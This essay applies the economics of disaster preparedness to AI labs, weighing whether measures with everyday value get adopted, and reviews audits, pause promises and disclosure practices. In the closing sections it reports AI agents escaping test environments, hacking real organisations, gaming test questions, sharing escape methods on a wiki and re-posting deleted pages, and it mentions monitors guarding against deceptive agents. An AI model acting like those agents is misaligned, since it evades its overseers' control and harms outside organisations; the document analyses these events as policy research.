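Side benefits carry over best to AI labs. They correspond to most of a measure's routine value, R, and a lab can measure them more easily than a town can. A town may need 30 years to learn whether its forecast was right, but a lab that keeps checkpoints can add up after one year how much computing time they saved and how many bad updates it reversed. Discounting hardly matters over such a short period. Labs can still double-count, though. If a rollback keeps customers from leaving, a lab should not count both the revenue it kept and the avoided cost of winning those customers back.

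The mismatch between who pays and who benefits also applies to AI labs, and a company has less reason than a government to overlook it. Tanner and Rentschler give two examples. A firm that installs solar panels in case the power grid fails can sell its spare electricity. A firm that installs sprinklers also protects the buildings next door, but the neighbours don't pay for that protection. At a lab, compute accounting is like the solar panels, because the lab keeps the savings. Telling other labs about a near miss is more like protecting the neighbours, because the other labs benefit without paying.

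A benefit-cost ratio that counts everyone's benefits therefore can't predict what a lab will do. Suppose a private company could build the embankment and charge drivers the full value of their shorter journeys, but collect nothing else. It would earn $6.1 million on a cost of $11.5 million, so it wouldn't build the embankment, even though the project returns $1.60 per dollar to the whole town.

The idea of unlocked activity applies only partly to AI labs. A hospital might be more willing to build on a model if the lab had agreed on a substitute for emergencies, and the lab would earn money from that hospital even in years without a catastrophe. But some of this value exists only because customers fear a disaster. That part would disappear if catastrophe were impossible, so it can't help a measure pass the funding test. Rivals may also share the gain, since a catastrophe at one lab could frighten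 every lab's customers.

Of the benefits counted in disaster economics, avoided losses apply least well to AI labs. A town can estimate its 4% chance of a flood from river records, but a lab has no such record for AI catastrophes. The lab would also probably bear only a small share of the losses.

Companies can gain from protecting outsiders if the law requires it. Tanner and colleagues cite case studies in which firms including National Grid and Rio Tinto said a key reason they invested in resilience was to meet regulations or stay ahead of them. A firm that complies avoids penalties and disputes with regulators even in years without a disaster. For a frontier lab, the size of that benefit depends on the rule, and fines as low as SB 53's add little to it.

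## Whether everyday benefits get disaster measures adopted and kept

Regulation can force protection on firms that would not choose it. Supporters of the triple dividend hope that people will choose it themselves once they see what it does for them in ordinary years. That hope depends on four premises:

1. People who decide on spending neglect losses that are rare.
2. They respond to benefits that arrive in ordinary years.
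3. Adding such benefits to a protective measure therefore makes them more likely to adopt it.
4. Everyday use then keeps the measure in working order until a disaster comes.

Most of the research is about voters and households. Lab managers have more time and better information, so they may behave differently.

### Neglect of rare losses

American voters seem to fit the first premise. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every US county with the federal disaster spending each county had received in the three years before each election. They adjusted for the county's usual political leaning and the national mood that year.

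When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, won no measurable support. In line with this, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

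Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The next project would probably do less good than the average one already built.

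One detail of the study is awkward for anyone who wants to sell protection through its everyday benefits. Voters rewarded relief only when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. They did not reward relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, even though its benefits were immediate. So voters may overlook shared benefits in general, and not only rare ones. A road on top of a flood embankment is also a shared benefit, and nothing in these results suggests that it would win the mayor any votes. (Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that.)

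Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked people whether they would re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The answers changed little in a second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid.

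Referendum results give this some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. The sample is tiny, and if one more had failed, the figure would have been 73%. Still, the results suggest that the public has some interest in prevention.

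Both studies could be right, because the survey told people what the governor had spent. Few voters know how much the federal government has spent on levees in their county, but they notice a relief cheque. Officials may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If the main problem is that voters don't see prevention spending, publicity might be enough, even for measures with no everyday benefits. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness and deliberately involved businesses and residents. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in those counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other causes.

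Public interest in disaster protection fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls used different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

Households also neglect their own risk of rare losses. According to slides by Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School, published by the conservation foundation RNRF (2020), many homeowners cancel their flood insurance after several years without a flood because they think it was a bad investment. Winter and Bullock's homeowner, who doesn't regret last year's fire insurance, may be less typical than they assume. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, federal officials found that 84% of residents in official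 flood-hazard zones had no flood insurance, although 45% were required to buy it.

Kunreuther, in *Improving the National Flood Insurance Program*, traces such mistakes to six biases, including myopia, amnesia and optimism. His slides also suggest that people completely ignore a danger if its probability seems below some threshold. A homeowner might dismiss a 1% yearly chance of a flood, although that means a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Regret can shift this threshold. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) reports that uninsured people who suffered a hurricane loss and felt very unhappy about it were more likely to insure against the next hurricane. Worry and regret affected how likely a flood had to be before people would pay for cover, but not the most they would pay.

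People do not always underrate rare events. Floodplain residents in New York City overestimate the chance of a flood and underestimate the damage, according to *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined the flood insurance policies of more than 100,000 households. Standard economic models predict that a household will pay small losses itself and buy limited cover for large ones. These households instead chose low deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and high coverage limits.

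People who have already decided to buy insurance are not typical of everyone at risk, but their choices suggest that people who take a danger seriously will pay a lot for protection. Lab leaders who considered a catastrophe likely might do the same, without needing to be persuaded by savings on computing time.

### Whether side benefits win support

Climate policy is the best place to look for evidence on the second and third premises, because campaigners have long debated whether to talk about jobs and health instead of rising temperatures. For *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) surveyed 6,196 people, mostly students, in 24 countries. They asked each person what their country would be like if it acted on climate change, and how willing they were to vote, change habits or give money for the cause.

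People who expected action on climate change to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. This link was about as strong as the one between believing that climate change is important and being willing to act. It also held among 908 people who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, had the weakest link overall.

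The study's design can't fully support the claim in its title. Bain and colleagues measured beliefs and willingness to act at the same time, rather than giving a message about economic progress to some people and not others. The cause could therefore run the other way, because someone who already supports climate action may assume that it is good for the economy. The researchers say that further work is needed to establish cause.

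Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested whether changing the justification for climate policy changes public support for it. In two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, they randomly assigned each person a text that justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, by economic benefits, by a stronger community or by better health. Some of the wording came from an earlier experiment by Bain's group that had found an effect. They then measured support for government policy, willingness to change personal behaviour and willingness to take political action.

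The texts made no statistically significant difference to any of the three. People who doubted that climate change was serious did not respond either, and in one experiment reading about the side benefits seemed, if anything, to lower their support for climate policy. Bernauer and McGrath think one reason is that Americans had already heard so many arguments about the climate that one more paragraph could hardly change their views. If they are right, a new argument might have more effect on support for preparing for AI catastrophes, which most people have heard far less about.

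Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, found 121 published experiments that varied the emphasis of an environmental message, and 92% of them reported a significant main effect. That count would make Bernauer and McGrath look like outliers, but it omits some results that were not significant. When the team surveyed the researchers, 50 of the 63 who replied had found such results. Of those 50, 38 had tried to publish them and 24 had succeeded, usually by including them in a paper with significant ones.

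Even if no message ever worked, about one test in 20 would come out significant by the usual standard. If each experiment tested one outcome, such selective publication could explain all 111 successes only if researchers had run about 2,200 experiments, which is hard to believe. But if each tested ten unrelated outcomes and reported the best, about 280 would be enough. So some of the effects are probably real, but the published record is a poor guide to how common or how large they are.

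Claims that a message works on one political group deserve even more caution. Fesenfeld and colleagues reanalysed ten American studies that had reported different effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents. In nine of them, the party differences were no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for other traits, such as age, that might also affect people's responses. Bernauer co-wrote this review and so has a stake in the argument, but the reanalysis used other teams' data.

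All of these experiments changed only the description of a policy. Changing the policy itself may work better. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that support for hypothetical climate proposals rose by 6 to 14 percentage points when they also included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs. This is a campaign group's summary, and some people may simply have liked the job guarantee. Still, adding a benefit to a policy is closer than rewording it to what engineers did in Kuala Lumpur, where they put a road for drivers in a flood tunnel.

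### From support to spending

Even a message that raises support may not lead to any spending. Survey respondents pay nothing to express approval, and they usually don't control a budget. People who approve of a flood wall in a survey may still oppose it when they see the tax bill, or care too little to mention it to their representative.

Some of the same studies show support weakening as people have to give up more themselves. Bernauer and McGrath's participants were more willing to support government climate policy than to act themselves. Bain and colleagues let people promise part of a possible $150 prize to an environmental group. Expecting economic and scientific progress was less strongly linked to these donations than to voting or personal habits.

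Stated support can still help predict whether a measure will be adopted, however. In 2006, Californians voted on whether to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Gilens and colleagues report that 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported the proposal in the last statewide poll, and it won 64.3% of the vote. But the proposal was specific, and the poll sampled the people who would decide. An opinion poll about AI safety would be much less useful for predicting what a lab's finance director will approve.

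Testing the third premise properly would require pairs of measures that give similar protection at similar cost, where only one of each pair is also useful in ordinary years. Researchers could then compare how many of each kind towns or companies adopted, and how many still worked ten years later. No study appears to have done this, for disasters or for AI.

The closest evidence comes from a study of how much South Florida residents would pay for different kinds of coastal protection, described in University of Miami's *Green climate adaptation infrastructure more cost-effective than gray, study finds* (2025). Mangroves and dunes reduce storm damage, shelter wildlife and attract tourists, whereas a seawall mainly holds back water. Residents' stated willingness to pay for a 10-mile mangrove project lasting 50 years came to $1.08 billion, or 4.7 times its $230 million cost. The ratios of willingness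 to pay to cost for mangrove and dune projects were more than double those for seawalls.

This fits the idea that people value side benefits, but it doesn't show that Florida plants mangroves more often than it builds seawalls. Nobody had to pay, and their cost may also give mangroves an advantage. A county engineer choosing between the two would also consider how quickly each could be in place and who owned the shoreline.

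### Keeping capacity in working order

The fourth premise is easier to study, because a disaster shows whether the capacity works. The best evidence comes from vaccination. Countries that vaccinate adults against seasonal flu do so to prevent illness every winter, but they can use the same clinics, records and staff to deliver a new vaccine in a pandemic. *CDC’s COVID-19 International Vaccine Implementation and Evaluation Program* explains that health officials in these countries practise each year by planning deliveries district by district, finding the groups who will need a pandemic vaccine first, training staff and finishing a campaign within a fixed time.

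Running a seasonal flu vaccination programme seems to help countries vaccinate people faster in a pandemic. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas* (Nogareda, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12 months after Covid vaccines arrived, countries with a flu programme had fully vaccinated an average of 47% of their people, compared with 22% in countries without one. Countries with programmes had also introduced pandemic flu vaccine faster in 2009.

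Nogareda and colleagues cite an assessment that considered income, staffing, trust in the vaccine and experience with childhood vaccination. Only the presence of a flu programme was associated with both a quick start and higher coverage. This helps answer the objection that richer countries are more likely to have flu programmes and were able to buy Covid vaccines sooner. In countries that already gave health workers flu vaccines, 83% of them had received at least one Covid dose, compared with 69% elsewhere. Most countries vaccinated health workers first, so shortages should have affected this group less, and the 14-point gap may be a better guide to the value of practice than the 25-point gap for the whole population. Many of the researchers work for the Pan American Health Organization, which helps to run these programmes.

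*Will Routine Annual Influenza Prevention and Control Systems Serve the United States* (2009), a paper listed by the research organisation RAND, concludes that the American system for seasonal flu is "necessary but not sufficient" for a pandemic. It also notes that health officials were not making full use of flu seasons to prepare for one, although some seasons bring vaccine shortages or unusually many deaths.

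Four other cases show how much depends on the kind of everyday use.

**Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh.** Bangladesh has built thousands of raised concrete shelters along its coast, and many of them are primary schools the rest of the year. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970 and another killed about 140,000 in 1991, while Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 in 2007. The shelters explain part of the decline, along with better forecasts, embankments and a large network of volunteers who warn people to leave. Because the shelters are also schools, teachers and parents have a reason to get a leaking roof repaired years before a storm. We can't tell from the death tolls how much school use helped, because so much else changed and no two cyclones are alike.

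After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, California gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen, replace or stop using for acute care any building at high risk of collapse. By 2030, their buildings must be able to keep operating after an earthquake. A stronger frame does nothing for patients in a year without an earthquake, so this is close to a catastrophe-only measure. The state postponed the 2008 deadline to 2013 for many hospitals, and to 2020 or later for some. In 2024 it let some small and rural hospitals apply to extend the 2030 deadline.

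That looks like strong evidence that measures without everyday benefits get put off, but the work is also estimated to cost tens of billions of dollars. Hospitals might have asked for extensions even if stronger buildings had saved them some money each year. The law did work, though slowly, and hospitals have now dealt with most of the buildings at risk of collapse. They would have been unlikely to do this for commercial reasons alone.

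In 2012 the US government chose three centres to develop and make vaccines, one of them run by Emergent BioSolutions. Commercial work was supposed to help keep the factories and their staff ready for a pandemic, when the government could call on them. When Covid came, the government reserved space at Emergent's Baltimore plant, which had little experience of production on that scale. In June 2020 a federal adviser warned that the plant lacked enough trained staff and had a history of quality problems.

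Emergent made both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines there. In early 2021, ingredients from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated and ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Congressional investigators later found that quality failures at the company had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, and the government ended the contract in November 2021. The everyday use that planners had counted on was too limited to prepare the plant. Sharing the building also created a new danger, as shared use had in Kuala Lumpur's tunnel.

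In the late 1990s, companies repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. They also listed their critical systems, checked their suppliers and wrote plans for working without computers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed offices and cut telephone lines in lower Manhattan, some firms and officials said these plans had helped them recover.

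This popular example of an unexpected benefit only weakly supports the fourth premise. The firms had prepared for a different emergency, not for everyday business, and their plans had had only 20 months to go out of date. Other firms had prepared because of terrorism itself. The New York Board of Trade, which lost its trading floor on 11 September, moved to a backup floor in Queens that it had set up after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The exchange had kept paying for the backup even though it had almost no everyday use. This is what we would expect from Wharton's finding about regret, and it shows that fear of a repeat can keep a catastrophe-only measure going for years.

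### When everyday use fills the spare capacity

Using the flu programmes and the shelters on ordinary days does not make them any less available in a crisis. A nurse who gave flu jabs in October can give a different vaccine in January. Spare capacity is different because it has to be empty to be useful in a crisis.

Suppose an earthquake sends 100 people who need beds to a 400-bed hospital. The number it can admit depends on how many beds were already occupied.

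| | 70% full | 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before the earthquake | 280 | 380 |
| Empty beds | 120 | 20 |
| New patients left without a bed | 0 | 80 |
| New patients left without a bed if 15% of existing patients can go home early | 0 | 23 |

The two hospitals each have 400 beds, so an inspector who counted beds would not learn which one could cope.

Ordinary changes in demand would justify some of the empty beds. If patients arrive independently of each other, a hospital with an average of 380 patients will need more than 400 beds about one day in seven. If the average is 360, which fills 90% of 400 beds, it will need more than 400 on only about six days a year. A manager who never thought about earthquakes might therefore keep around 40 beds free. The other 80 empty beds in the hospital that is 70% full have no everyday purpose.

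Leaving those 80 beds empty is also expensive. If each routine patient brings in $500 a day more than their care costs, filling the beds would earn $14.6 million a year. If an earthquake of this size happens once every 20 years, the hospital would give up an average of $292 million to be ready for each one. A manager who fills the beds will look efficient in the 19 years out of 20 without an earthquake, and may have changed jobs before one happens.

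Vaccine factories have a version of this problem. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* explains that higher sales of seasonal flu vaccine lead to more manufacturing capacity that can be switched to a pandemic vaccine. But a production line that switches stops making seasonal vaccine, which people still need.

Whether everyday use is a threat to crisis capacity depends mainly on how fast people can stop it.

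| Everyday use | What has to stop | How quickly it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Road in a flood tunnel | Traffic | 45 minutes in the operators' plan |
| School in a cyclone shelter | Lessons | Within hours, if forecasters give warning |
| Vaccine factory | Production of another vaccine | Typically weeks, because staff must clean and re-equip the line |
| Hospital ward | Care of people who are already ill | Days for some patients, not at all for others |

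Kuala Lumpur's operators could open their flood tunnel to cars because they also had a river forecast, closing times and the authority to turn drivers away. A hospital can copy part of this by reserving some beds for patients whose operations can wait, so that doctors can clear those beds in a day. It would still need someone with the authority to cancel those operations before emergency patients arrive.

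Spare chips at an AI lab are more like the tunnel than the ward, because staff can free them quickly. If the lab needs extra machines to run an older model during a rollback, staff can stop a training run within minutes and restart it later from a checkpoint. The lab could use its spare chips every day and still keep most of their value for a crisis, as long as on-call staff are allowed to interrupt the run.

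## What AI labs have adopted, and why

If everyday benefits matter to AI labs too, we would expect more labs to have adopted measures that pay for themselves in normal times than measures that help only in a catastrophe. We would also expect labs to have abandoned fewer of the measures that pay for themselves.

### Sorting the federal practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, ranging from limiting what agents can reach to informing the public. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), they are especially for labs working with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

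In the table, "ordinary security" means work that any large software company already pays for to keep out thieves and recover from faults. Much of it would also help in a catastrophe, but it can be funded without mentioning catastrophe. Dual-purpose practices are those that labs have to build or adapt for AI agents and that also save them money in a normal year. A lab gains little from catastrophe-only practices unless something terrible happens or nearly happens.

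| Practice | Group | Reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Ordinary security | Narrow permissions and restricted networks also stop thieves | Some parts are only for agents, such as limiting messages between them |
| 2. Staff readiness | Dual-purpose | Severity scores and trained staff also shorten ordinary outages | Drills for rogue agents have less everyday use |
| 3. Monitoring | Dual-purpose | Catches agents that cheat or waste computing time | Little |
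| 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Dual-purpose | Reduces false alarms | Serious: guarding a monitor against a deceptive agent may earn nothing |
| 5. Keeping evidence | Ordinary security | Logs help engineers trace bugs and break-ins | Little |
| 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Dual-purpose | Frees chips from faulty jobs | Little |
| 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Dual-purpose | Prevents a second outage | Serious: each day of delay holds up research |
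| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Catastrophe-only | Mostly helps the other organisation | Serious: it may keep a customer or avoid a lawsuit |
| 9. Notifying government | Catastrophe-only | Lets officials respond and warn others | Little, unless a law punishes silence |
| 10. Informing the public | Catastrophe-only | Helps other labs find the same fault | Some: openness may win trust |

The last three practices don't fit their group perfectly, because they can help outsiders even without a catastrophe. For example, a hospital that learns of an agent on its server benefits that week. So if labs neglect these practices, the reason may be that outsiders get most of the benefit, more than that catastrophes are rare.

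Nobody has yet audited labs against the ten practices, which are less than two months old. The incidents of summer 2026 give some idea of the safeguards labs had before the practices came out. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Cybersecurity experts said the test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring tools.

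This suggests that labs don't reliably adopt measures that pay for themselves. Technical controls are the most ordinary practice on the list, yet several of the richest labs had neglected them in their test environments. One possible reason is that test environments have no customers, so ordinary security has less routine value there than in the systems that run a lab's products.

Labs have adopted automated monitoring, which is cheaper than human review. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

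### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of labs' promises, and it covers what companies had published by the end of 2024. It examines eight voluntary commitments on AI safety that the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023 and that Apple also made in 2024. The team broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers separately scored every answer for each company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

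Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The results for individual questions are more useful here because some of the promised actions are much better for business than others.

| Action | Companies with public evidence of it (of 16) | Likely everyday return |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a model can do | 16 | High, because it advertises the product |
| Joining a forum for sharing safety information | 16 | Low, but joining costs little |
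| Sharing information with other companies | 9 | Low |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 | Low |
| Testing models for every risk the commitments list | 2 | Low for risks such as biological weapons |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | High, because it protects trade secrets |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 | Low |

Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why every company reported its models' capabilities. The rest of the table fits that explanation only loosely. All 16 companies joined a forum that earned them little, probably because joining was easy. Only Anthropic gave evidence of an insider-threat programme, though any company with valuable secrets might want one.

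Protecting model weights looks like the clearest counterexample. Weights are among a lab's most valuable property, yet the average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9%. That can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and nobody scored above 66.7%, because the average could then be at most 20.8%.)

Some of the 11 companies had a good reason. Several mostly did not develop their own models, and Meta gave away the weights of its main model. But the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the leading American labs, averaged only about 44% for protecting weights, compared with 74% across all their commitments.

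Secrecy is a better explanation for the 17%. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues could credit companies only for what they had made public, so the figure measures disclosure and is only weak evidence that labs neglect their weights. OpenAI has since written that it encrypts its weights, monitors them continuously and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access.

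Companies scored an average of 34% on bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and half of the companies scored zero. Secrecy can't explain these scores, because a company has to advertise a bounty for it to work. Finding flaws is also useful in any year, so the low scores are probably stronger evidence against the thesis than the score for weights.

The kind of company also mattered a great deal, with Forum members averaging 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Larger labs may have more staff to carry out promises, more to fear from regulators, or more pressure from their peers. A lab that does more of everything, including things that earn it nothing, has reasons to act besides routine value.

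### Written policies and expert grades

By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy on severe risks from their most capable models. These policies typically describe which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many contain each kind of promise. All 12 promised safeguards on released models, and 11 promised to protect model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six set both.

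We would expect this order if companies avoid promises that could make them give up a product. But METR counted statements, and a company can promise to protect its weights without doing it well.

These policies also fit the thesis poorly, because companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023 even though they mostly concern severe harms that have never happened. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. However, a policy document costs little to produce, and it may reassure customers, recruits and politicians even if no catastrophe occurs.

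The third audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on judgement. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index was published in July, but the experts considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect that summer's break-ins.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
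|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The low grades in this area don't prove that labs neglect measures that help only in a catastrophe, because the area also includes monitoring the models a lab uses internally, which has routine value. The experts also graded against a fixed standard, so the low grades may partly reflect a harder problem.

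In risk assessment, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its main model. Such a trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, for instance by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. The leading labs did, however, test their models directly for dangerous abilities. Both kinds of test matter mainly for preventing catastrophes, so usefulness in normal times can't explain why labs run only the direct tests.

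Low cost probably explains why labs have adopted direct tests, even if the tests have no routine value. Under the adoption rule, a measure with no routine value can still pass if its cost, C, is low enough. Direct tests are relatively quick. Large laboratory trials take longer, and Anthropic, which has supported one on biological risks, found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

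### What became of promises to pause

A promise to pause AI development prepares a lab for catastrophe but earns it almost nothing in a normal year. A lab that kept the promise could also lose its place in the market.

Anthropic made the best-known commitment to pause training in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic may still pause, but its firmer commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

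Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had expected dangerous abilities to be easy to recognise, but its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and this did not prove they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

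People disagree about how firm the old promise was. An Anthropic employee's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

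The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

- OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.
- Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but the reviewers concluded that it had "effectively voided" earlier promises to pause. METR had still listed the framework in December 2025 as containing conditions for halting development, so either Google changed the text later or the two audits read it differently.

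The reviewers found that all the developers' frameworks allow a lab to apply its rules less strictly if its competitors don't have similar ones. According to the Institute, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause, but only if several companies and countries stopped together on terms they could verify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends this position most fully, on the grounds that if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless labs set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In the adoption rule, A is the loss that a pause would avert. If customers move to a rival's equally dangerous model, A may be close to zero, while C includes all the lost sales.

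This is a good argument about misuse by customers, but it is weaker when the danger comes from a lab's own agents, because stopping those agents removes that danger whatever rivals do. Anthropic also says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its training in July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Real damage to another company and an urgent need for repairs seem to have caused a pause when no written threshold had.

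Anthropic did keep some measures that are useful only against catastrophe. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. These do little for ordinary customers and sometimes get in their way, but Version 3.4 commits the company to maintaining or improving them. Anthropic says it put them in place "at reasonable costs". Neither the promise it kept nor the one it dropped has much routine value, so the main difference between them is cost.

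The company's other firm plans are closer to dual-purpose, since both would help protect its business in a normal year. It intends to collect logs of all critical AI development and search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also wants its own staff and tools to become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bounty programme combined.

It is hard to tell whether dual-purpose measures generally last longer. Anyone can spot a dropped promise by comparing two versions of a public policy, but outsiders will probably never know if a lab stops holding drills or keeping logs. Pause promises may therefore look less durable than routine measures partly because their removal is easier to notice.

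### The wiki incident

OpenAI's process for disclosing misaligned behaviour is a good test of other explanations for why labs adopt safety measures, because the dates are known and the process has little obvious value in normal times.

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. They were supposed to be doing timed research tasks on the web. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they used the wiki to share answers and ways of escaping their test environment. Some tried to work out how the test generated its questions so they could predict the next ones. The agents left about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. When a moderator started deleting the posts in June, the agents put up backup pages.

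On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The posts stopped the next day. OpenAI did not tell the public about the episode for more than ten weeks.

On 4 September, outside researchers published a report based on the wiki's edit history, from which they had recovered the deleted pages. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and promised a framework for disclosing such cases. It published the framework on 16 September.

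OpenAI said it had traditionally described misalignment in research publications. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, Reuters relied on two anonymous sources when it reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

**A recent incident.** OpenAI had an agent-filled wiki in June and a far more serious breach in July. It took eight weeks after admitting its role in the breach to publish rules for disclosing misalignment. The breach probably made the wiki a much bigger story and may have started work on the rules, but a recent incident was not enough on its own to produce them.

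**Public exposure** best fits the timing, since the promise came within a day of the report. Exposure can change a lab's decision by raising the expected cost of silence. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a lab $10 million in bad publicity, while being caught hiding it costs $50 million. If the lab sees a 10% chance of being caught, silence has an expected cost of $5 million and is the cheaper choice. If outsiders show that they can recover deleted pages and the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost of silence rises to $25 million and disclosing becomes cheaper.

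However, twelve days is a short time to write a company-wide policy, so OpenAI may already have had a draft. In that case, the researchers had more effect on when OpenAI adopted the process than on whether it did.

No law clearly required it. As The Next Web points out, a dormant wiki full of posts fits none of the categories in the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI had reasons to worry about future laws and lawsuits. Fifteen states had demanded that it preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and it said it was discussing disclosure with dozens of regulators.

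**Competition** seems the weakest explanation. A company that discloses bad news gives its rivals something to use against it, so competition would ordinarily discourage disclosure. A lab might still hope to win customers by appearing more honest than the others, but OpenAI had shown no hurry to do so before 4 September.

### Where the causes overlap

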